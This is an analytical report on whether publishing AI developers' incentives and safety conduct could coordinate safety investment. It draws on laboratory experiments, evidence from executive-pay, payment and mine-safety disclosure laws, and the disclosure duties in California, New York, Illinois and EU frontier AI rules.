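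In 19 of the groups, the bonus rate rose from 6 to 10 after ten rounds. Many members worked harder in response, whichever kind of feedback they had. The lowest effort then kept rising under full feedback, as the members who had lagged behind caught up, but it levelled off almost immediately under limited feedback, where average effort began to fall.

The difference came mostly from the members who raised their effort first. In both conditions, members whose effort exceeded the group's lowest tended to cut it in the next round, but the average cut was 75% larger under limited feedback. A member who sees only that the lowest effort is still zero can't tell whether one colleague is holding back or all three are. Waiting may be worthwhile if it's only one, but probably not if it's all three.

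This is the nearest laboratory test of the claim that disclosure can coordinate safety investment, and it supports disclosing conduct more than disclosing incentives. Groups with limited feedback knew exactly what everyone stood to gain and still often failed to coordinate. For AI developers, limited feedback is like knowing that the industry's safety is poor without knowing which companies are spending to improve it. A regulator could help by publishing each developer's safety spending, including spending that has not yet produced results.

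Brandts and Cooper's subjects had nothing to learn about each other's incentives, so the results do not show that information about incentives is useless. Subjects also received full feedback after each choice, which helped them with the next one. They could afford to lose money for several rounds while slower members of their group caught up, whereas a developer may get only a few chances to delay a major release.

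The experiment also included 20 groups whose bonus rate started at 10 and fell to 6 for the last ten rounds. Full feedback raised effort in the early rounds but did not significantly change how groups responded to the cut, since effort did not collapse in either condition. Visibility may therefore matter more for establishing good behaviour than for preserving it.

Brandts and Cooper expect that competing sellers would also find it easier to collude if they could see each other's actions, but they describe the experimental evidence as mixed. In some experiments, sellers competed harder when they could see what their rivals had done.

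### A race with visible moves

Players in the weak-link game don't benefit from being ahead of the others. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) gave players a reason to get ahead. They analysed the choices of 338 people recruited through Prolific, an online research platform. Each person represented a technology company and played against one rival.

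In every round, each of the two players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward by one step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also paid more in the round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

Only winners could suffer a setback, in which they lost everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

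The payoffs make this race less of a dilemma than it first appears. For players who always make the same choice, the rules imply these expected points over nine rounds, the average length of a race:

| Maximum risk | Safe against Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

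At a maximum risk of 10%, Unsafe is better whatever the rival does, and both players do slightly better if both choose it than if both choose Safe. At 60% and 90%, a player limited to always Safe or always Unsafe would want to match the rival, as in an assurance game. But players could also mix the two. At a maximum risk of 90%, a player who chooses Unsafe in one of nine rounds against a rival who is always Safe wins the prize with only a 10% chance of a setback, for an expected 99 points. A tiny cut in safety can therefore decide who wins, as in Armstrong and colleagues' race model.

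From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, 55.8% at 60% and 56.4% at 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be safer at 90% than at 60%, and that a player's willingness to gamble would influence how often they chose Unsafe, but neither prediction held. The researchers added the 10% group later, and its players were much more likely to be South African than those in the 60% group. Once the analysis accounts for such differences between players, the risk level has no significant effect.

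The rival's last move was a better predictor. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high if the rival had just chosen it, controlling for the player's own last move and position in the race. The estimate is smaller and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance in the pre-registered type of model, which gives each pair its own baseline. Part of the association may therefore come from pairs in which both players were inclined to choose Unsafe anyway.

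The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker. Fernández Domingos and Han estimate that, when both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26%. For a player who would choose Unsafe 50% of the time when level, that means about 43% when one step ahead and 57% when one step behind. The estimate is only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant when the model omits the player's first-round choice (p = 0.113).

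The effect also seems to depend on the player's previous choice. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the coefficients add up to a small effect in the opposite direction, with a lead slightly raising the odds of choosing Unsafe again. Players who often choose Unsafe tend to get ahead, which makes it hard to separate the effect of position from habit. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that these analyses were exploratory and do not establish cause and effect.

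Players knew they had the same instructions and payoffs, and they could see each other's previous choice, total earnings, accumulated risk and progress. They couldn't see how willing the other was to gamble, but that information would probably not have helped them, since a player's own attitude to risk did not predict their choices. If the same were true of companies, rivals would learn more from a record of past releases than from evidence about a chief executive's character. However, a bonus contract differs from a general attitude to risk because it changes the payoffs.

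Seeing a rival's actions seems to have helped the groups in the weak-link game, but it could let unsafe behaviour spread in a race. Fernández Domingos and Han recommend transparency as a way to reduce the pressure to match an unsafe rival, and they list it among the measures future experiments should test. However, all their players had the same information, so the experiment can't show whether hiding the rival's moves would have led them to act more safely.

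### How people read silence

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the unravelling argument with pairs of players, a sender and a receiver. The sender privately learned a whole number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more if the guess was high, and receivers earned more if it was accurate.

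If disclosure unravelled fully, only senders with a 1 would stay silent. In practice, senders revealed high numbers and withheld low ones, and many receivers guessed too high when senders stayed silent. Senders predicted receivers' reactions accurately on average, and those who expected more lenient guesses withheld more.

Leniency sustains silence because it rewards senders who withhold low numbers. Suppose all senders with a 1 or a 2 stay silent, and the two numbers are equally common. Receivers should then guess 1.5 on average. If they guess 2.5 instead, a sender with a 2 gains by staying silent. Even a little misplaced trust can therefore stop unravelling before it reaches the lowest numbers.

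Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism when receivers did not get repeated feedback, and people who read company filings often don't get it either. An investor who sees no mention of a launch bonus may never find out whether there was one, so can't learn how much to distrust the omission. Rival developers employ analysts and know the industry, so they may be harder to fool than the students in the experiment. Customers and the public have less expertise and less reason to study the filings, so the experiment strengthens the case for mandatory over voluntary disclosure when they are the audience.

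A regulator could also supply some of the missing feedback. If it later discovered a term that a developer had omitted, it could publish that term next to the original filing, so that readers learned what the omission had meant.

### Admitting a conflict of interest

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore directly tested disclosure of incentives. Students estimated the value of coins in a jar they saw only briefly and from a distance, after receiving suggestions from advisers who had a closer look. Some advisers earned more if the student's estimate was accurate. Others earned more if it was high, which gave them a conflict of interest. Only some of the students with these advisers were told about the conflict.

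Advisers suggested about $16 on average when they were paid more for accuracy, $20 when they had a hidden conflict of interest and $24 when the conflict was disclosed. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Disclosure therefore benefited the advisers and hurt the estimators it was meant to protect.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore suggested two reasons for the increased bias. Advisers may exaggerate more because they expect listeners to discount what they hear. They may also feel that a warning gives them moral permission to pursue their own interests. The same researchers found further evidence for both explanations in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

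After disclosing that its executives earn a bonus for good safety results, an AI developer might likewise feel freer to present those results favourably to customers or a regulator. The experiment is less relevant to how rivals decide what to spend on safety, because a developer does not have to take its competitor's advice. But it shows that people can know about an incentive without correctly judging how strongly it affects behaviour.

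The advisers in the 2005 experiment could not refuse the conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) ran three experiments in which advisers could refuse it. Both mandatory and voluntary disclosure led more advisers to do so, so that they could truthfully report having no conflict. Sah and Loewenstein conclude that disclosure works better for conflicts people can avoid than for those they can't. This fits the earlier argument that boards may rewrite bonus plans before publishing them. The finding suggests that disclosure will work better for a launch bonus, which a board can drop, than for a developer's basic need for revenue.

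Disclosure can also help when the audience can punish bad advice. Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, found that advisers were less biased when their listeners both knew about the conflict and could pay to penalise them. A disclosure-only regulator would have to rely on customers, investors or employees to penalise developers, and their threat to do so would be weaker if leaving the developer was expensive for them.

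### From students to a few large companies

Laboratory subjects have much less at stake than AI developers. In the race experiment, the prize was £2 and the maximum bonus for the whole session was £5. A student can risk trusting a stranger to cooperate out of curiosity, while a developer that delays a model may lose billions of dollars in sales. Companies also make decisions through boards, lawyers and technical staff, who can analyse a rival's contract at length but may disagree about how to respond.

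Some features of the experiments match the industry fairly well. The group size of four is close to the number of leading developers, and Brandts and Cooper kept the same people together for all 30 rounds, much as real competitors face the same rivals over time. But their subjects were anonymous, equally capable and unable to talk, whereas developers have public reputations, hire each other's staff and differ in money and computing power. Communication might help developers coordinate on safety, while unequal resources might make them suspicious of each other's motives.

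The race experiment also left out harm to others. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an accident with a frontier model could hurt rivals and people with no connection to the industry. The experiment can't show whether players would be more careful because their choices endangered others, or less careful because they would not bear all of the harm themselves.

Student experiments are better at showing how a disclosure rule works than how large its effect would be. If a rule fails even when the instructions are clear, everyone knows the payoffs and nobody can lie, its supporters need to explain why it would work in a more complicated industry. Developers might also respond differently from students to a rule that succeeds under those conditions. Repeating the experiment with company executives and larger payments would help show whether the result depends on using students.

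### The missing experiment

None of these studies randomly varies whether players see a rival's incentives before choosing how much to spend on safety. A simple experiment based on the two-developer example could do this. A computer would privately give each player either an ordinary contract or a committed one, which pays enough to make investing worthwhile even if the other player does not invest. Everyone would know the share of committed contracts, q. Each player would choose once whether to invest, then meet a new partner in the next round.

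The researchers would randomly assign pairs to one of four conditions:

- **Secrecy:** players see only their own contract.
- **Prior disclosure:** players see each other's contracts before choosing.
- **Late disclosure:** players see each other's contracts after choosing.
- **Conduct disclosure:** players see what their partner chose in an earlier round, but not the partner's contract.

If players are pessimistic, the earlier calculations predict that both investing will be 42 percentage points more likely under prior disclosure than under secrecy when q is 0.3, and 25 points less likely when q is 0.5. A few dozen pairs in each condition would be enough to detect differences that large. Real players will probably be less consistent than the theory assumes, so researchers should plan for smaller effects and recruit more people.

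Before each choice, players would also estimate the chance that their partner will invest, and would earn a small payment for accuracy. If disclosure changed investment but not these estimates, it would not be working by changing what players expect. If ordinary players under secrecy already expected most ordinary rivals to invest, the pessimistic assumption would be wrong and disclosure could contribute less.

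Another version could use the dilemma payoffs, under which prior disclosure should have no effect. Researchers could also represent harm to outsiders by having an accident cancel a donation to charity. In another version, a third player acting as the board would choose each contract, knowing whether the rival would see it. This would test whether disclosure leads boards to add safety bonuses or to replace them with rewards for speed.

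The most useful comparison for a regulator may be between prior and late disclosure. If both conditions produced the same level of investment, there would be little reason to require developers to publish their incentives before their rivals set their safety budgets.

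## What happened when other industries had to publish pay, payments and safety records

No government has run that experiment on companies. But many disclosure laws applied to some companies before others or exempted some altogether, so economists can compare companies that had to disclose with those that did not. This lets them study real boards with real money at stake, although something besides the law may have changed at the same time.

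### Executive pay in the 1930s

American companies almost never published their executives' pay before 1933. By then, lawsuits had revealed that the president of Bethlehem Steel received $1.6 million for 1929 and that the head of American Tobacco received almost $2 million. The Senate asked the Federal Trade Commission to collect pay records, which became public in February 1934, and the Securities Exchange Act of that year led to annual disclosure. Politicians hoped that fear of public backlash would make boards cut pay without a legal cap.

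In *Does Disclosure affect CEO Pay Setting?*, Mas (2016) compared the pay of the highest-paid executive at each of 369 listed companies with the 99.5th percentile of American wage income. Few of these executives earned less than that benchmark. Between 1932 and 1934, executive pay rose by about 6% relative to it, and the increase was larger after he adjusted for changes in the companies' market value.

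Pay also became more uniform. Its variance fell by 23%, and a company's size and industry better predicted what it paid. Companies that had paid less than expected for their size and industry gave larger raises, while those that had paid more than expected generally did not cut pay. The exception was the very top, where the 99.5th percentile of executive pay fell by 78% relative to the benchmark. Mas suggests that boards used the new information to match their peers' pay, and that public anger restrained only the most conspicuous salaries.

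Disclosure may also have weakened executives' incentives. For every $1,000 that a company gained in market value, its top executive's pay rose by about 34 cents before 1933 and by 6 cents afterwards.

The main reason to doubt these results is that the country was in the Great Depression. Every listed company came under the law at once, so Mas had no similar companies outside it to compare them with. The top income tax rate had also jumped from 25% to 63% in 1932. He found no such convergence in hourly wages across factories, which is evidence against a general economic cause but doesn't rule out one that affected only executives.

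If AI developers' boards behaved like company boards in the 1930s, a developer without safety bonuses might add them after seeing that its peers offered them. But if most developers tied pay to growth, publishing their contracts could spread that practice instead.

### Publishing how bonuses work

In 2006, the SEC began requiring companies to include a Compensation Discussion and Analysis in their filings. Companies already had to publish how much they paid their top executives. Now they also had to disclose information about incentives by explaining how they set that pay, including which performance measures they used.

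*Assessing the Effects of Mandated Compensation Disclosures* (Gipper, 2016) studies a 2006 US rule that made companies explain executive pay in a section called Compensation Discussion and Analysis. Companies whose financial year ended in December had to comply almost a year before those with a year-end between September and November. Managers at the companies that complied first received 15% more in total pay than managers at the others, and 8% more in cash, or about $60,000 for the average manager. Chicago Booth's *How More Pay Disclosure Has Pushed Up Executive Compensation* puts the increase in total pay at 14%. Gipper found a similar link between disclosure and pay in 2012, when Congress let some newly listed companies leave the section out.

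The effect was weaker when the later group came under the rule. Gipper acknowledges that 15% may therefore be an overestimate, although the weaker result could also mean that pay at the December companies, by then the comparison group, was still rising.

One possible reason for the increase is poaching. Wells Fargo had warned the SEC that competitors would use the information to lure away its best employees. The increases were largest among managers with short records and those at smaller companies, whom recruiters probably knew least about. Another possible reason is that a published formula limits the board's discretion. A manager who works well in a year when the chosen measure turns out badly can no longer count on the board to adjust his pay, so he wants higher pay to accept the risk.

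Gipper found that pay became more varied after the 2006 rule, whereas Mas found that it became more uniform after the 1934 disclosures. This may be because the 1934 disclosures gave boards an amount to copy, while the 2006 rule gave them a formula to keep to. *Why Have CEO Pay Levels Become Less Diverse* (2026) reports that variation in chief executives' pay has fallen by almost 40% since 2007, as both high and low pay moved towards the median. Gipper compared pay over only two years at a time, so boards may have begun to copy each other later. But many other things have changed since 2007, so the timing of the fall alone is weak evidence of the rule's effect.

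An AI developer's promise to rivals is more believable if its board finds it hard to deviate from a published safety bonus. The developer may have to pay higher salaries in exchange for that credibility.

### Who notices executive pay

Other evidence suggests that disclosure can lower pay when it mainly reaches the press and the public. Between 1993 and 1996, the SEC moved company filings onto EDGAR, its online database, in stages. *Does Enhanced Disclosure Curb CEO Pay?* (Babenko, Bennett and Wang) compared companies that joined at different times. Press coverage of executive pay increased after a company joined, and its chief executive's total pay fell by 7–10%. The highest-paid executives were affected most, as in the 1930s. Most of the cut came from shares and options, so chief executives' incentives also weakened.

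EDGAR mainly made existing information easier to find, so a regulator may be able to change behaviour by improving access to documents that developers already publish. However, the result shows that the public may react more to the size of a reward than to what it is for. A large grant of shares that vests over ten years could look worse in a headline than a smaller bonus for an early launch, even if the grant gives the executive more reason to be careful.

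Since 2018, American listed companies have had to publish the ratio of the chief executive's pay to the median employee's. Biddle (2022) describes research from the University at Buffalo which found that the average chief executive's total pay did not change, but that companies limited components that might attract bad publicity, such as stock awards and perks. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Pay-Ratio Mandate Has Helped Bridge the CEO-Worker Pay Gap* (2025) takes a more favourable view of the rule. Both could be right if companies narrowed the ratio by paying their workers more.

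Public pressure has had a clearer effect on government pay. Another study by Mas, which Gipper describes, found that the pay of city managers in California fell by about 8% after disclosure, and that more of them left their jobs. Voters can punish the officials who set a city manager's pay, but most people who dislike an AI executive's bonus have no comparable power over the developer's board.

### Bonuses written for rivals

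The 2006 rule also let competitors read each other's bonus plans. Fershtman and Judd's model predicts that firms will then tie pay to revenue if this makes rivals compete less aggressively. *Compensation disclosures and strategic commitment* (Bloomfield, 2021) found that firms with large market shares in industries where rivals respond this way added revenue-based pay after the rule. Spending on production rose and profit margins fell at around the same time, as the model also predicts.

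*Compensation Disclosures and the Weaponization of Executive Pay* (Bloomfield, 2018), an earlier version of the research, covers 866 companies from 2002 to 2009. In industries where rivals tend to back off when a company competes aggressively, about 15% of companies already linked their chief executive's pay to revenue, and roughly another 10% started doing so in their first year under the disclosure rule. More than 15% of companies with above-median market shares started that year, compared with less than 7% of the rest. Companies that came under the rule in 2006 changed their pay plans that year, and those that came under it in 2007 changed theirs in 2007. Bloomfield found no similar change in industries where aggression provokes more aggression.

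Companies seem to have read their rivals' pay plans and responded to them once the rule made the plans public. Before the rule, a company's production costs had no detectable link with its rivals' use of revenue-based pay. Afterwards, in industries where companies tend to back off when a rival competes aggressively, a one-standard-deviation increase in rivals' use of revenue-based pay went with a 2.6% fall in the company's own production costs. A company's own adoption of revenue-based pay went with a 5% increase in its production costs both before and after the rule, so the contracts influenced the managers who worked under them even before they had to be public.

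This is the closest the field evidence comes to comparing secrecy with disclosure of rivals' incentives. Its main weakness is that nobody can directly observe whether an industry's firms back off or fight back. Bloomfield used three indirect measures, based on how rivals' sales relate to a firm's profits, how much the industry relies on plant and equipment, and how much it spends on research and advertising. The last two are almost uncorrelated, yet all three give similar results. The correlation with rivals' production costs is harder to interpret because something else may have affected both.

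Companies could also have had ordinary reasons to adopt revenue-based pay, such as protecting managers from costs they can't control. But Bloomfield found no matching change in bonuses for earnings or cash flow, or in the share of pay that depended on performance. A rival explanation would have to account for why only revenue bonuses changed, mainly at large firms, and just as disclosure began.

The rule may have mattered because earlier announcements were unreliable. Bloomfield cites Morse, Nanda and Seru (2011), who found that companies routinely departed from pay plans they had published voluntarily. A pay consultant told him that boards had become more reluctant to depart from their plans because they would have to explain the change in the next filing. A duty to report can therefore strengthen a commitment even if the board remains legally free to change it.

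These results suggest that disclosure could lead AI developers' boards to publish growth bonuses in head-start markets, where they would have the same reason to do so. The results are weaker evidence about shared-risk markets, where safety bonuses would be useful. Boards did not add revenue bonuses in industries where one firm's aggressive competition provokes the same from its rivals, but this does not show that they adopted incentives to compete less aggressively.

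### The American rule on risky pay

After the 2008 financial crisis, the SEC adopted a disclosure rule specifically about incentives that create risk, Item 402(s) of Regulation S-K (its rulebook for the non-financial parts of company filings). Since 2010, the rule has required all listed companies except smaller ones to discuss their pay policies for employees, including those below executive level, if risks from those policies are reasonably likely to have a material adverse effect on the company.

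The rule's examples of policies that might require discussion include policies at a business unit that carries much of the company's risk, and bonuses paid when an employee completes a task even though the risk from the task lasts much longer. A bonus for launching a powerful AI model would fit the second example well.

Companies have reported very little under Item 402(s). Many publish a short statement that they have reviewed their pay policies and found no risk that meets the test. They often list safeguards, such as caps on bonuses, a mix of performance measures, and the power to reclaim pay after misconduct. Companies have rarely admitted a material risk. Because nearly all of them give the same answer, researchers have little variation from which to estimate the rule's effect.

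Part of the problem is that a company that finds no material risk has no duty to say so under Item 402(s). Silence therefore officially means that the company found no such risk, whereas the unravelling argument relies on readers assuming the worst about a company that says nothing. The company also makes the judgement itself, and an executive who designed a bonus plan is unlikely to volunteer that it is dangerous.

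Like Strauss's proposal for AI disclosure, the test doesn't cover harm that never costs the company anything. A developer could therefore leave out a bonus for launching early if the bonus mainly endangered the public.

A regulator could improve on the rule by asking for facts, such as the share of pay that depends on launches, instead of an opinion. It could also require an explicit answer from everyone, so that an omission would be a breach. Bloomfield could detect a response to the 2006 rule because companies had to name the measures behind their bonuses, which competitors could compare.

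### When an employer knows that others are watching

Disclosure can change how one party bargains with many others. Since 2004, 18 American states and the District of Columbia have passed laws that bar employers from punishing workers who discuss their pay. Between 2010 and 2018, the share of private-sector employees whose employers forbade it fell from 33.2% to 9.9% in states that passed these laws, and fell much less elsewhere.

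Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson (2021), in *Equilibrium Effects of Pay Transparency*, compared private-sector wages before and after each state's pay transparency law, using differences in when states acted. Average wages fell by 2.2% in the first year and were 2.7% lower by the third. They attribute the fall to employers' stronger bargaining position. If one worker asks for a raise, the employer can credibly reply that everyone else would find out and ask for the same. Workers who expect to learn what their colleagues earn also ask for less at first, because they can renegotiate later.

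Differences between groups of workers support this explanation. Wages fell by 3.2% among workers with a four-year college degree, who are more likely to negotiate individually, but hardly changed among those without one. In a comparison of nine studies from five countries, these kinds of laws also reduced wages less where more workers belonged to unions. The main doubts are whether the timing of the state laws was related to local wage trends, and whether some other difference between graduates and non-graduates explains the result. Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson estimate that changes in who had a job explain less than a third of the fall.

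The result can reverse when pay is disclosed across companies instead of among colleagues. *Is Pay Transparency Good?* (Cullen 2023) reviews evidence that disclosure across companies encourages workers to apply to better-paying employers and makes employers compete harder for them. The increase in managers' pay that Gipper found fits this pattern, since every recruiter could see the disclosures he studied.

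An investor or cloud provider that deals with several AI developers is in a similar position to the employer. It might privately let one developer postpone a payment while the developer finished its safety tests. If the contract were public, the other developers would ask for the same terms, so the investor or provider might refuse everyone. It would not refuse if it wanted all the developers to be more careful and could afford to help them all.

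Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson's model also gives a reason to make disclosure compulsory. In the model, an employer may gain from promising to publish everyone's pay, because new recruits will then ask for less. But once it has hired them, it would rather not update the list, so an employer that cannot bind itself to transparency ends up choosing secrecy, even if a binding commitment would be more profitable.

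### Payments to doctors

The Physician Payments Sunshine Act of 2010 requires drug companies to disclose any payments or gifts worth more than $10 that they give doctors. Its supporters expected patients to be wary of doctors who took money, and doctors to refuse it to protect their reputations. Some states already had similar laws, so researchers can use them as a comparison group in which transparency did not change.

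Amaral-Garcia, Calzolari and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency and competition for influence*, studied American cardiologists who prescribed a newer type of blood thinner. They measured how far each doctor favoured one brand by adding up the squares of each brand's percentage share of the doctor's prescriptions. A doctor who splits prescriptions 60–40 between two brands scores 5,200, and one who splits them 70–30 scores 5,800.

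Between 2014, when the first national data appeared at the end of the year, and 2018, the average score changed as follows:

| | States newly under disclosure | States with earlier laws | Difference in change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 5,217 to 5,450 | 5,774 to 5,393 | 613 |
| Payments from drug companies | 5,208 to 5,620 | 4,510 to 4,282 | 640 |

Each difference is about 12% of the 2014 level in the states newly under disclosure. Individual doctors therefore seem to have become more attached to one brand and to have received more of their money from one company. But about 62% of the effect on prescriptions comes from the fall in concentration in the comparison states. The result relies on the assumption that, without the law, prescription concentration would have fallen equally everywhere. Amaral-Garcia and colleagues report that a more detailed analysis gives similar results.

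In this explanation, the important readers of payment disclosures are rival drug companies. A company that can see what its competitors pay a doctor can offer him more on condition that he takes little from them. Each company wins over the doctors who already preferred its drug, and its competitors stop trying to sway them. In the model, this doesn't happen if the companies already know everything about the doctors' preferences. The best outcomes for the companies are then the same with or without disclosure.

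Disclosure has a better effect where the companies want the same thing. They all want doctors to treat more patients and to avoid an older, cheaper drug. As each doctor's main supplier displaces the others, the companies put less combined pressure on the doctor to prescribe new drugs. Even so, Amaral-Garcia and colleagues estimate that disclosure reduced welfare overall, although their February 2026 draft leaves the amount blank. They estimate that a ban on payments would have increased welfare.

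Changing most of a doctor's prescriptions would have required large payments. A doctor with 40 suitable patients might normally prescribe one brand to 10 of them, a second brand to another 10, and neither to the remaining 20. The maker of either brand would have had to pay him more than $50,000 a year to prescribe its drug to all 40. The average cardiologist received about $1,500 a year from the makers of these drugs. Payments of that size mostly affect prescriptions for patients for whom the doctor has almost no preference between treatments.

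Amaral-Garcia and colleagues also cite two related studies. Chen et al. (2019) found evidence consistent with fewer doctors accepting payments after disclosure and those who still accepted them receiving more. Guo et al. (2021) found that payments from diabetes drug makers became polarised in a similar way.

Cloud providers and investors could use published AI contracts as the drug companies used published payments. A provider might offer a developer cheaper computing power if the developer bought little from other providers, which would leave each developer more dependent on a single supplier. But if all providers want developers to release models quickly, the same logic suggests their combined pressure for quick releases would weaken. The comparison is loose, since a large developer negotiates formal contracts and can play suppliers against each other more easily than a cardiologist can.

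### Safety records

Disclosure of conduct has a more encouraging record. After an explosion killed 29 people at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia in April 2010, Congress required mine owners that file with the SEC to include their safety violations in their financial reports. These violations were already public on a government website, so the law mostly put them where investors would see them.

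Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports*, compared mines whose owners had to include safety records in their SEC filings with mines whose owners did not file with the SEC. Safety citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% relative to the comparison mines, while output per worker fell by about 0.9%. The fall in productivity suggests that the owners put resources into safety and did not just improve their paperwork. Share prices and mutual fund holdings also responded to reports of imminent danger at a mine, which suggests that investors read the disclosures.

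The main doubt is that the disaster itself may have made other listed mine owners more careful. A listed company owned the mine, and the others may have feared a similar scandal. Christensen and colleagues found little sign that stricter government enforcement explained the result, but a change in owners' attitudes is harder to rule out.

Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, studied a simpler form of disclosure. In 2009, the American workplace-safety agency began issuing press releases about employers whose penalties exceeded a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. Employers just above and just below the cutoff had committed similar violations, but only those above it were usually named in a press release.

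Johnson found that after a press release, inspectors recorded 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres. He estimates that the agency would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. His evidence suggests that employers wanted to avoid a costly reaction from their workers. The estimate applies to cases near the cutoff and to local employers, so it may not hold for frontier AI developers, which are few and already in the news.

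### Why the safety disclosures worked better

Workers, regulators and most investors agree that a safety record is better when it shows fewer injuries. Publishing a growth bonus, however, can push a developer in several directions at once, because the bonus may please shareholders, alarm the public and either deter or provoke a rival. These conflicting pressures help explain why the incentive disclosures often changed pay in ways their supporters had not intended.

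The mining and workplace disclosures were based on violations of existing rules that inspectors had found. Frontier developers run many of their own tests, and experts still disagree about which results indicate danger. A law that copied the format of the mining disclosures without comparable inspectors would let developers choose much of what readers saw.

Requiring disclosure of conduct can also do harm. Bloomfield cites two well-known 2003 studies. Jin and Leslie found that restaurants became cleaner when they had to show customers their hygiene scores. But Dranove and colleagues found that hospitals and doctors turned away the sickest patients when their results became public, and concluded that patients were worse off overall. An AI developer judged by its published test results might avoid the tests it expected to fail.

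Neither safety study tests whether disclosure can solve an assurance game, in which each company would invest in safety if it expected the others to. A mine owner who installs better ventilation protects the miners whatever other owners do, and the employers in Johnson's study learned about the consequences of being caught, not about other employers' willingness to invest. Bloomfield's study is the only one here in which companies seem to have changed their behavior after learning about a rival's incentives, and those incentives rewarded sales rather than safety.

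Researchers may also struggle to measure similar effects on AI developers. The mining study could detect a 13% fall in injuries because many mines had injuries every year. There are only a handful of AI developers and few serious accidents, so a disclosure duty could reduce risk by 13% without anyone being able to tell. A regulator would have to track safety spending or testing time instead, and decide in advance what change would count as success.

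The table sets out how far the audiences in these cases resemble those for frontier AI.

| What companies disclosed | Who reacted | Effect | Comparable audience for frontier AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives' pay, 1934 | Boards, press and public | Average pay rose 6% relative to other high earners; the very highest fell 78% | Partly: boards can compare pay, but have few close peers |
| How companies set executives' pay, 2006 | Boards and probably recruiters | Managers' total pay rose 15% | Yes: developers compete for scarce staff |
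| Revenue bonuses, 2006 | Competitors | Large firms added them; rivals' production costs fell | Yes: a few developers watch each other closely, but may speed up instead |
| Material risks from pay, Item 402(s) | Hardly anyone | Almost no company reported such a risk | Partly: investors in listed developers |
| Pay among colleagues | Employers | Wages fell 2.2% in the first year | Partly: investors and cloud providers that deal with several developers |
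| Payments to doctors | Rival drug companies | Prescriptions became about 12% more concentrated | Partly: rival cloud providers and investors |
| Mine-safety violations | Investors and mine owners | Citations fell 11% and injuries 13% | Partly: investors exist, but comparable safety records do not |
| Workplace-safety penalties | Nearby employers, probably wary of their workers | Violations fell 73% at similar workplaces nearby | Yes: skilled employees can leave or speak out, though there are fewer agreed rules to enforce |

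## What frontier AI laws require developers to disclose

Frontier AI laws require developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risk, what their tests found and what has gone wrong, but almost nothing about who gains from an early release. New York will require a statement of ownership, and the European Union's code of practice has a provision on the incentives of risk staff. Neither these rules nor those in California and Illinois require developers to publish their executives' bonuses.

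### Four sets of rules

California acted first with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (reproduced in the legal database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Its strictest duties apply to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a frontier AI framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that results from a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

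New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same thresholds and imposes most of the same duties from January 1, 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the final version, signed by Governor Kathy Hochul on March 27, 2026, lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write rules. Illinois followed in July with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as largely following the other two states but adding annual independent third-party audits.

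The EU's AI Act covers models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. As Kodama and Chen explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026), developers can comply by following a code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed. Meta has not signed it, so it must show another way that it meets its obligations.

The table sorts the main disclosure duties by kind.

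| Duty | Kind | Recipient | Timing | Verification | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: safety framework | Conduct | Public | Always available; changes within 30 days | No compulsory audit; ban on false statements | $1 million per violation |
| California: report on each new model | Conduct | Public | Before or at release | As above | As above |
| California: risks from internal use | Conduct | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on the developer's own schedule | As above | As above |
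| California: critical safety incidents | Conduct | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are at risk | The office reviews reports | As above |
| New York: framework and model reports | Conduct | Public | As in California | State office, with a university centre | $1 million, then $3 million per further violation |
| New York: risks from internal use | Conduct | State office, in confidence | Quarterly, or on an agreed schedule | Ban on false statements | As above |
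| New York: critical safety incidents | Conduct | State office, in confidence | 72 hours; 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are at risk | The office reviews reports | As above |
| New York: ownership statement | Arrangement | State office | Before developing or operating a model in the state; every two years | Penalty for false information | $1,000 a day, on top of other penalties |
| Illinois: safety practices and incidents | Conduct | Public for safety practices | In stages from 2027; framework from 2028 | Annual independent audit from 2028 | Civil penalty, with a separate cap for repeat violations |
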